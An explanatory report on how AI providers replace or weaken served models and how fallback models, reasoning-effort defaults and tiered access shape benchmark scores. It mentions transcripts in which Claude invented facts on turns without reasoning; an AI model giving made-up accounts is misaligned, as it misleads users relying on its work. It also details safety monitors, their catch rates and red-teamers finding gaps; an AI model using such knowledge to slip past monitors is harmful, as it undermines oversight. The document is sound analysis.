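# Whether AI providers serve weakened answers to some customers, and what fallback models and tiered access do to benchmark scores

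## What happens between a request and an answer

Most people and companies that use a large language model send text over the internet to a provider, whose computers run the model and send back an answer. Some do this through an app such as ChatGPT. Others write programs that call the provider's application programming interface (API), name the model they want in each request, and pay by the token, a short piece of text. Either way, the customer picks a model by name, and the answer comes from the *served model*, which includes a set of model weights, the settings they run with, the filters around them and sometimes a substitute model.

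The model that answers a request may not be the one the customer believes they bought. Large models are expensive to run and customers want fast replies, so a company that hosts them has an incentive to run a smaller or compressed version instead, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. Customers have trouble noticing because a weaker model also gets most ordinary questions right, and if a provider swaps models on only some requests, no single response will reveal it, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting such swaps.

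### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer pays for a model sold as "Model X" and asks it to find a bug in a payroll program.

The provider first checks the customer's account. In an app, the subscription determines which models a person can use and for how many messages. Under the late-2026 rules in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. These rules are public, but free users may not be able to predict their limits. OpenAI warned in *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, which covers an earlier model, that free limits might vary with "system conditions". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* also describes a setting that lets a company's administrator send employees' reasoning requests to a smaller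 model.

Some providers also offer *tiered access*, which gives vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. For its cybersecurity programmes, OpenAI includes a field in the response showing which programme applied. The field is null if the account lacked authorization and the request silently fell back to standard treatment, so programmers need to know how to interpret that value.

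Next, the provider matches the name to a particular model. The name may identify a *snapshot*, which is one fixed version of a model, or it may be an *alias*, which the provider can point at a new version. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates to the alias chat-latest between late June and late November 2026. Google updates its "latest" aliases with every new release and emails customers two weeks ahead.

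A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it will keep pointing to the same model. Google gave gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name, but after deprecating that model it began routing requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to keeping one snapshot behind each name such as claude-sonnet-4-6, even though these names look like aliases because they carry no date. That commitment covers the weights and configuration. Anthropic reserves the right to change the surrounding systems, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each token), and acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

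A *safety classifier* is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and flags those on restricted topics. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's classifiers cover files, web search results and stored memory as well as what the programmer types. A stray passage in an attached document can therefore set one off. The *router*, the software that decides which model receives a request, can act on the flag by *rerouting* the request, which means sending it to a model other than the one the customer chose. The *fallback model* is the weaker model that answers when a request to the stronger one is flagged.

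Checks can also apply to a whole account, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* distinguishes these from checks on individual requests. Under an account-level check, the payroll question could go to a weaker model because of something the programmer asked last week. Whether the programmer finds out depends on the provider's notices and, for API customers, on whether anyone reads the logs.

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes what happens next in Anthropic's coding tool. The software combines the question with the conversation so far, any open files, and a *system prompt*, which holds standing instructions to the model. A tokenizer turns all of this text into a list of integers. The model then uses its weights, billions of numbers fixed during training, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the list and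 repeats the calculation, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes through the weights. An extra line in the system prompt, such as an instruction to keep explanations under three sentences, changes the answer the programmer gets without changing the weights. App users normally cannot see the system prompt, and API customers, who write their own, cannot directly see anything the provider adds.

*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much computation a model spends thinking before it answers. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for Claude models, from low to max, which also affect how often the model calls tools and how much it writes when calling them. Customers can set the level, but many keep the default, which can change between models. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default, while Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium. A company that upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the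 level therefore gets less effort than before. Anthropic documents this plainly, but a customer could easily miss it.

Numerical precision is harder for a customer to observe than anything described so far. *Quantization* means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and roughly 15 at 4 bits. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the quality of three open models. At 4 bits, most of the accuracy losses were under two percentage points. At 3 bits, the losses depended heavily on the method and the task. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, solved 23 of 30 competition mathematics problems at full precision, 19 after one common method of 3-bit compression and 6 after another. Even the worse of those two versions lost only two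 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, so a customer who tried a few easy questions would not have noticed a problem.

In the same experiments, the version that solved 6 problems also wrote nearly four times as many reasoning tokens as the original, on average across the reasoning tests. A customer who pays by the token would have paid more for worse answers. Each test had no more than 100 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the fall from 23 problems solved to 6 is far larger than that.

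Finally, the answer comes back with metadata. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a format that is among the more detailed. One field names the model that wrote the message, and another gives the reason it stopped. After a fallback, a marker shows where one model took over from another, alongside a record of each attempt. For about an hour, the system may send later turns in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. The marker does not appear on those turns because no model declined them, so the programmer has to check the model name each time. Microsoft provides a "system fingerprint" that customers can watch for changes in the systems behind the API.

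None of these fields gives the numerical precision or the full system prompt. Some useful data is also no longer available. OpenAI does not supply log probabilities (the model's numerical confidence in each token) for GPT-6 Astra. All metadata comes from whoever runs the endpoint. If the programmer buys access through a gateway, a company that resells many developers' models behind one address, the metadata comes from that reseller. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes how this arrangement breaks the link between the model a client requests and the one that handles the call.

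### Replacing a model and weakening it

All the changes along this path either replace the chosen model or weaken it. If a provider replaced Model X with other weights, an accurate "model" field would reveal the switch. The field would still correctly read "Model X" if the provider weakened the model instead, by running the same weights, or a compressed copy of them, with less effort, lower precision or worse instructions. Weakening is therefore harder to detect from labels. It is also harder to argue about, since a model at low effort is arguably still the product on the price list.

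Judging a change also depends on whether it is intended or accidental, whether the provider discloses or hides it, and what triggers it. The trigger may be the topic of the request, the customer's identity or plan, or server load. The cases below are invented.

| Invented case | Replaced or weakened | Intended? | Disclosed? | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 messages a day, an app switches to a smaller model and shows its name | Replaced | Yes | Yes | Plan |
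| A gardener's question about pesticides sets off a chemistry filter, and a labelled fallback model answers | Replaced | Yes, though the flag is a mistake | Yes | Topic |
| A host runs a 3-bit copy of the model on busy evenings and tells nobody | Weakened | Yes | No | Server load |
| Overflow traffic reaches spare machines where a wrong setting cuts the reasoning short | Weakened | No | No | Server load |
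| A provider adds an instruction to be vague to every request from a rival firm | Weakened | Yes | No | Customer |

The bottom three cases are all *silent downgrades*, changes, intentional or not, that make answers worse without the customer being told. *Hidden weakening* is the narrower practice of making the chosen model itself answer worse on certain requests without notice, as in the case of the rival firm. The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is about hidden weakening.

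An intended downgrade and an accidental one can look identical to the customer. The evidence that distinguishes them usually has to come from inside the company, as a policy, an admission, or an engineer's account of a fault. Even proof that models were swapped does not show why, since *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* lists misconfiguration and cost control alongside misrepresentation as possible causes.

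What triggers the change determines how an outsider can detect it. Trivia questions won't trigger a chemistry filter. Tests run at four in the morning may miss a compressed copy of the model that runs only at peak hours. If only a rival firm gets vague answers, nobody outside that firm would see them.

### What a benchmark score is a score of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and several outside organisations also run tests. Epoch AI, a research group, runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from official leaderboards and primary sources. Artificial Analysis also tests models after release, while METR and Apollo Research focus on safety evaluations. According to the essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, people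 cite other figures more often than those from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis.

Developers' reported scores have held up fairly well. Epoch AI re-ran GPQA, a set of hard science questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025, and most of the developers' scores were close to its own. A larger problem is that two honestly reported scores for one model can differ a great deal, because each depends on which model the provider actually served to the tester and on the test conditions.

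McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, show that a model's benchmark score can depend substantially on how much computation it is allowed. They call such scores "protocol-dependent". The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they allowed 5 million tokens per question, compared with a typical 64,000. They also let models submit answers repeatedly. Larger budgets substantially raised scores on that exam, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and on tests of command-line work and hacking. Newer models reached higher scores with the large budgets, so a test on a tight budget can understate their abilities the most.

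The software around a model also affects its benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides the choices that affect a score into how the test is set up and how the tester accesses the model, which includes the choice of API provider. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, changing only the program that controls the model and gives it tools shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI found that scores varied most between API providers. The package that loads the weights and generates text may also affect scores, and *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares five such packages to find out how much.

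Suppose two testers run the same 100 questions on Model X. One buys access from the developer, sets effort to high and records a score of 82. The other uses a cheap host that runs a compressed copy, leaves effort at the default and records 71. Both publish their results under the name "Model X", and neither has made an error. Anyone who combines these results has to choose how to handle the difference. For its index of overall capability, Epoch AI takes the highest score for each benchmark across effort settings and providers. That suits an estimate of a model's best performance, but a customer on default settings should expect weaker results.

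UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the institute's testing software Inspect, warns that a task the model refuses typically scores zero, so it can't be told apart from one the model tried and failed. If the tester turns on a fallback model, some answers come from a different model, and the published score depends on which model gets credit for them.

The disputes over these practices concern two questions. The first is whether providers replace or weaken models on purpose, and if so, for whom and with what notice. The second is how much refusals, fallback models and special access change the scores people use to compare models.

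## Faults, cost savings and server load

The most common suspicion about AI providers is that they quietly make a model worse when computing power runs short. With flat-rate subscriptions, they have a clear motive. A subscriber pays the same fee however long the model thinks, so cutting the thinking short saves the provider money and frees its chips for other customers. API customers pay by the token, so providers can instead gain from background changes that make customers buy more tokens, as the column *Relying on LLMs is nearly impossible when AI vendors keep changing things* (2026) points out.

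The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which published two detailed accounts of its failures. The accounts describe several accidents and one deliberate cut in reasoning effort. Nobody outside the company has publicly proved that it secretly lowered answer quality to cope with demand.

### The serving faults of August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in mid-September, described three separate faults that overlapped in time.

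The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to the way engineers spread traffic across machines unintentionally increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

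On 25 August Anthropic introduced another fault when it misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimisation meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected.

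The remaining fault, also from late August, was in the step that picks each token. Claude computes the probabilities of possible next tokens with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for the chips, was converting some of them to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the system therefore ranked different tokens as the most probable, and the top token was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024, but removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the code in a way they believed fixed the cause. The workaround had been masking a worse problem in approximate top-k, a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens quickly without sorting them all exactly. For certain combinations of model and workload, the shortcut returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

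Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and removed the new code from that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing complaints that fitted the pattern. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but removed the code there too. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

None of these faults looks like a deliberate cut in quality. Stray Thai characters are an unlikely result of an attempt to save money, and Anthropic published code that reproduces the compiler fault, so outsiders can examine it. For the misrouting, they have only the company's word. But both the corrupted characters and the top-k fault arose from techniques meant to make Claude faster and cheaper to run without changing its answers. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of the company's first public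 notice, records Anthropic's acknowledgement that it often makes changes to improve efficiency.

Anthropic disclosed the faults late and in pieces. Its first notice covered only a decline in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 that lasted 56.5 hours. *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), published on 9 September, reported two more bugs and described the Sonnet 4 problem as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. Customers learned that the problem had peaked at 16% of requests and affected 30% of Claude Code users only when the full account came out eight days later.

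That delay added to the suspicion. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) notes that the trouble overlapped with new usage limits on Claude Code, dated 28 August. It argues that Anthropic either rushed out the limits and broke something, or lowered quality to manage load and lied about it. The overlap in time doesn't establish either explanation, and the misrouting began more than three weeks before the limits.

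Anthropic ran benchmarks, had engineers try the model by hand, and released changes to small groups first, which should have caught the faults. But Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still finish a benchmark task despite occasional errors. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, and the engineers did not connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's ordinary traffic change.

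### The Claude Code changes of early 2026

Complaints rose again in March 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who called the API directly were unaffected.

The earliest of these changes was the deliberate one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort by default. For some users, the model then thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, after its own tests had shown that this gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. It restored high effort on 7 April and called the cut "the wrong tradeoff".

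Anthropic disclosed the cut. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces the release notes, which announced medium effort for two groups of subscribers and explained how to change it. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote as bcherny on the forum Hacker News that the program had also shown users a dialog about the change and displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. One programmer replied that he had known nothing about it until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result. Anthropic later made the setting more prominent, but most users still left it on medium.

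On 26 March Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles old reasoning. The program normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that on each turn Claude has a record of why it made a particular edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity the cached text is gone, and the system has to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that work, engineers decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the program deleted it on every turn from then on. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, the program deleted even the current reasoning. Claude had less and less record of what it was doing, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

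The bug also kept breaking the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast. A company secretly trying to save computing power would be unlikely to choose a method that used more of it. The engineers had meant to save some processing without affecting Claude's memory. They fixed the bug on 10 April, fifteen days after releasing it.

The last change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic released it on 16 April with an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction made Claude worse at coding, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. Anthropic's account mentions a notice to users about the effort default but none about the deleted reasoning or the new instruction.

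Internal tests missed these problems for mundane reasons. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. It passed human and automated code review, several layers of automated tests, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the engineers, one of them a change in how the program displayed reasoning, and finding the cause took more than a week. The length limits had gone through several weeks of testing without revealing a problem. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only after they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run the broader tests on every change to the prompt.

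The three causes Anthropic gave in April are probably not the full explanation. They do not include *adaptive thinking*, which Anthropic introduced in February and which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. In another forum post, Cherny described five transcripts from a user whose requests had all been sent at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and it was correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Five transcripts are a small sample, but they suggest a problem that neither the default setting nor the deletion bug explains.

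### Was a shortage of computing power the reason?

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, gave reasons for suspicion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. The company had suffered outages, tightened usage limits at peak hours, and announced fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing capacity, though OpenAI, as a competitor, has an interest in believing that.

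According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the change in default effort but denied that it had anything to do with limited computing power or with Mythos, a larger model it was holding back at the time. Cherny gave delay and token use as the reasons, and called the new level a "sweet spot" for most users. Nobody disputes that Anthropic wanted Claude to use fewer tokens, but people disagree about whom this was meant to benefit. Lower effort makes a subscriber's allowance last longer and also reduces the load on Anthropic's servers. No public document shows how much each benefit influenced the decision.

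The most detailed outside evidence was an analysis posted on GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to Nolan, it found that between late February and early March, Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once. The analysis linked this to shallower thinking. Cherny replied that the thinking appeared shallower partly because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning and stored transcripts no longer contained it, although the model was still producing it.

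His reply weakens the estimate of how much Claude's thinking had decreased. It does less to explain why Claude was reading fewer files, because hiding text from the user would not change that. A lower effort setting would, since it also governs how many files Claude reads, as Hallie explains in Anthropic's guide. The analysis gives good reason to think Claude's behaviour had changed, but logs of that behaviour cannot establish Anthropic's motive.

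### Effort by plan, and a redirected Gemini preview

For part of this period the default effort depended on what the customer paid for. The March release notes named only the Max and Team plans. In April Cherny said Anthropic would test high effort for Team and Enterprise customers. AI Tool Briefing's *Claude's Hidden Performance Cut* quotes the changelog entry of 7 April announcing the return of high effort for Team and Enterprise customers, people using an API key, and customers of three cloud services. The entry does not mention Pro or Max, the plans that individuals buy. According to Anthropic, every user had high effort or above by 23 April, but the company gave no separate date for Pro and Max subscribers.

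Individuals may therefore have spent up to two weeks on a lower default than business customers. Most of them could have changed it, but Nolan reported that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, could not at the time. The difference was intentional, and Anthropic disclosed it in a changelog. The lower default for individuals fits the theory that Anthropic was economising on flat-rate customers. But the 7 April entry also shows that people who paid by the token had been on medium effort, and a lower default would have reduced Anthropic's revenue from them.

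Defaults have also risen. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* announced a default of "xhigh", one step above high, and the company automatically moved everyone who had never chosen a level up to it.

Google's best-known case began in May 2025, when it released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and pointed the previous preview's name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, at the new model. Google did this deliberately, announced it with the release and presented the new version as an improvement. But customers reasonably expect a model name with a date in it to refer to a fixed snapshot. Developers who had tested their software on the March version began getting answers from different weights without having changed anything. This broke their expectation about the name, but it isn't evidence that Google cut quality to save money.

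### What the denials cover

Anthropic has denied several times, in slightly different words, that it weakens its models when demand is high. On 9 September 2025 it wrote that it would "never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, read this as a direct answer to the accusation that it was degrading models to save money. In a fuller account that month, Anthropic wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In April 2026 it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models".

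| Part of the service | Change on record | What Anthropic denies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | Altering them without a new version number |
| Serving software | Faults of August and September 2025 | Lowering quality on purpose because of demand or load |
| Default effort | Cut from high to medium, March 2026 | That a shortage of computing power was the reason |
| Claude Code's system prompt | Length limits, April 2026 | Any intention to make the models worse |
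| Usage limits | Tighter at peak hours, 2026 | Nothing, since the denials concern quality and not quantity |

The cut in effort is the hardest to reconcile with these statements. Anthropic chose a setting that it knew gave slightly worse results, and seven weeks later wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Both can be true only if "our models" means the weights and the systems that run them, not the settings Anthropic chooses for its products. Hallie makes the same distinction, describing the choice of model as a choice of fixed weights and treating effort separately. This makes sense to an engineer, but a subscriber who never changes the settings sees only the answer.

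The denials are also about intention, so an accident does not contradict them, even if it began with an attempt to save computation. They apply only to Anthropic, so they are not evidence of how other companies run their models.

### Why complaints are weak evidence, and why many were right

Chance alone produces many complaints. Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks that programmers give it, and each programmer gives it ten a week. A programmer will see four or fewer successes in about one week out of 21. Among a million such programmers, about 47,000 would have a week that bad even if the model never changed, and they are more likely than the others to post about it. Detecting a real fall from 70% to 67% takes far more data than anyone gathers through casual use. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, a tester would need roughly 3,750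 tasks from before the change and as many from after it.

Benchmarks run by outsiders can mislead too. During the 2026 complaints, the company BridgeMind reported that Opus 4.6's score on its test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The article *Mystery solved* notes that some researchers rejected the comparison because the two runs differed in scope. Scores can differ by a point or two even when a test is repeated carefully. Engineers at Anthropic ran 227 programming problems ten times each and found that giving the test machines five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 percentage points.

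People's standards and habits also change. A programmer who was happy in February when Claude fixed one function may by April be asking it to reorganise a whole codebase, and may mistake the extra failures for a decline in the model. New competitors also change what people compare Claude with. Willison pointed out that the 2025 faults coincided with the arrival of GPT-5, which he considered a serious rival to Claude for writing code.

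Instructions written for an older model can cause problems with a newer one. A commenter in the discussion of Cherny's post recalled that earlier Claude models over-engineered programs, and that many people still kept instructions telling them not to. A newer model that already tends to make simple fixes may take those instructions too far. Another commenter compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the same code at the same effort and found the newer model slower and much worse, but the comparison was not fair because Opus 4.6 was also referring back to an earlier failed conversation.

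For reasons like these, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. He considered the August 2025 fault notable because it was real. In April 2026, he again accepted that complaints had real causes. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributed two months of complaints about Claude Code to faults in the software around the models.

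The users were right in these cases partly because the damage fell unevenly. Had the original misrouting been spread evenly over all requests, it could have lowered a 70% success rate to 69.4% at most, a drop nobody would notice. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. A small number of people had whole sessions go bad while most noticed nothing. The 2026 deletion bug was similar, since it spoiled only sessions that users had left and resumed. An average over all traffic hides this kind of damage, even though the affected users notice it immediately.

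Heavy users also do the kind of work where lower effort matters. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) gave one mid-priced model a program with eight planted faults and a set of ten mathematics problems. He ran each task three times at low, medium and high effort, and all eighteen runs got full marks. High effort only took longer, by about half on the code and a third on the mathematics. He warned that such a small test can't show how effort affects long, difficult work, where published benchmarks do show gains from more effort. Someone who asks for small fixes could have used Claude Code all through March without getting worse results, but an engineer with a large codebase had good reason to complain.

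The most useful complaints described something that neither chance nor a user's bad mood could explain, such as Thai script in an English answer or a model forgetting why it had made an edit five minutes earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users had made it possible to find and fix the faults.

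## Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Most of the documented declines in Claude's answers were accidents. Rerouting is deliberate.

ChatGPT adopted an early form of this routing in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and the app began choosing between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. That autumn, OpenAI started sending some sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model, even when the user had selected an older model such as GPT-4o, arguing that the reasoning model would handle them better. In cybersecurity and biology, providers instead send requests to a less capable model because they worry about how much the more capable one could help an attacker.

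### From flag to answer

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage safety monitor. A fast classifier first decides whether text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about the text and assigns it to a category. "Low risk dual use" covers educational and legitimate work that someone could misuse. "High risk dual use" includes complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning. The most serious category, harmful actions, includes working malware and password theft. The monitor covers the user's prompts and the model's answers and tool calls, so a harmless question can still lead to a flag if the answer contains restricted material.

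If the flag comes before the model has written anything, the system can run the same request on the fallback model. If it comes partway through an answer on Anthropic's API, a customer who receives text as the model writes it keeps what has already arrived, and the fallback model continues from there. A customer who waits for the complete answer doesn't see the partial one, and the fallback model starts again without it, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

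A flag can also affect later requests. OpenAI keeps a running tally of risk for each account. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the classifier may flag the conversation again if it still contains the original request.

The customer may learn of the switch from a notice, a label on the answer or a model name in a log. In February 2026, most versions of OpenAI's coding tool showed the switch only in the log.

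### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding tool Codex, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The model had passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations, though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it belonged in that class. In one evaluation, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was releasing the model under unusually tight controls and delaying full access for developers.

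OpenAI disclosed the rerouting policy on release day in the system card, which mentioned "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". OpenAI's guide to the safeguards named that model as GPT-5.2. But when OpenAI wrote the guide, only the latest test version of its command-line program showed users a message when their requests were rerouted. The company promised to add these messages to its other programs "in the next few days".

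A subscriber writing in *Ask HN* (2026) noticed one afternoon that Codex had become much slower and felt different. Neither impression is strong evidence that the model had changed. Another user, in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, found GPT-5.3-Codex itself about three times slower than its predecessor. But the subscriber turned on detailed logging, and an entry from 12 February showed that OpenAI had answered with a different model, gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, which the log identified correctly.

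Some flags were mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged in its guide that it might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and said it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, one commenter wrote that OpenAI had wrongly flagged some users because of a bug, which it appeared to have fixed. The commenter also quoted OpenAI's announcement of its vetting programme, which warned that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". Few readers would have gathered from that phrase that a different model might answer them. Another commenter objected to rerouting even when it worked as planned, calling it stealing to charge for one model and give the task to a worse one without consent.

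At the time, OpenAI applied the checks to whole accounts, though it planned to judge individual requests in most cases later. Affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by proving their identity and joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted users. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a forum user complained about having to supply government ID and a video selfie on top of paying $2,400 a year. The subscriber who had found GPT-5.2 in the logs reported that the switch happened again even on a verified account.

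API customers get an error instead of an answer from a substitute model. Under the late-2026 rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious traffic passes a threshold can temporarily lose access to OpenAI's most cyber-capable models. If a business does not send OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, one user's behaviour can make the whole business lose access. Losing access is harsher than rerouting, but the customer can see from the error that the chosen model did not answer.

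For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave Codex users more choice. When a request looks risky, Codex shows a message that it needs additional safety checks, and the answer continues if it passes them. Codex may offer the user a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model, but OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". If an account has made many recent risky requests, Codex can apply the extra check to all its requests, whatever the subject.

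Users may still not learn what they did to be flagged. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a paying Codex user asked OpenAI which activity had triggered the warning, because the email did not give enough information to tell.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It catches 950 dangerous requests, misses 50, and also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Fewer than one in twenty of the 20,930 flagged requests are dangerous.

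The classifier in this invented example is fairly accurate, but it produces 21 false alarms for every dangerous request it catches because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests.

Catching the last few dangerous requests means wrongly flagging many more harmless ones. Suppose the provider makes the classifier more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The change catches another 40 dangerous requests and adds 29,970 false alarms.

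OpenAI made a similar trade with the Codex monitor, writing that it tried to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible even if that meant blocking some low-risk work. It tested the monitor's second stage on deliberately difficult examples labelled by cybersecurity experts. The monitor caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in the restricted categories. These rates do not carry over to everyday traffic, where most requests are easier to judge but dangerous ones are much rarer. Testers who spent 2,151 hours looking for gaps in an earlier configuration found 132 cases that it should have blocked.

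How much a false alarm hurts the user depends on how the provider handles flagged requests. If it refuses them all, 19,980 harmless requests in the invented example go unanswered. If it uses a fallback model, those requests get weaker-model answers, which may be just as good when the question is easy.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a built-in fallback. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version that Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (copying a model by training another on its answers). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic announced all this in the launch post and said it would tell users whenever it switched models.

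The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. As an example, it cited a test from gene therapy, where researchers use simple viruses to carry genes into cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, without explicit training for the task. The same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It said it hoped to narrow the filter as soon as possible.

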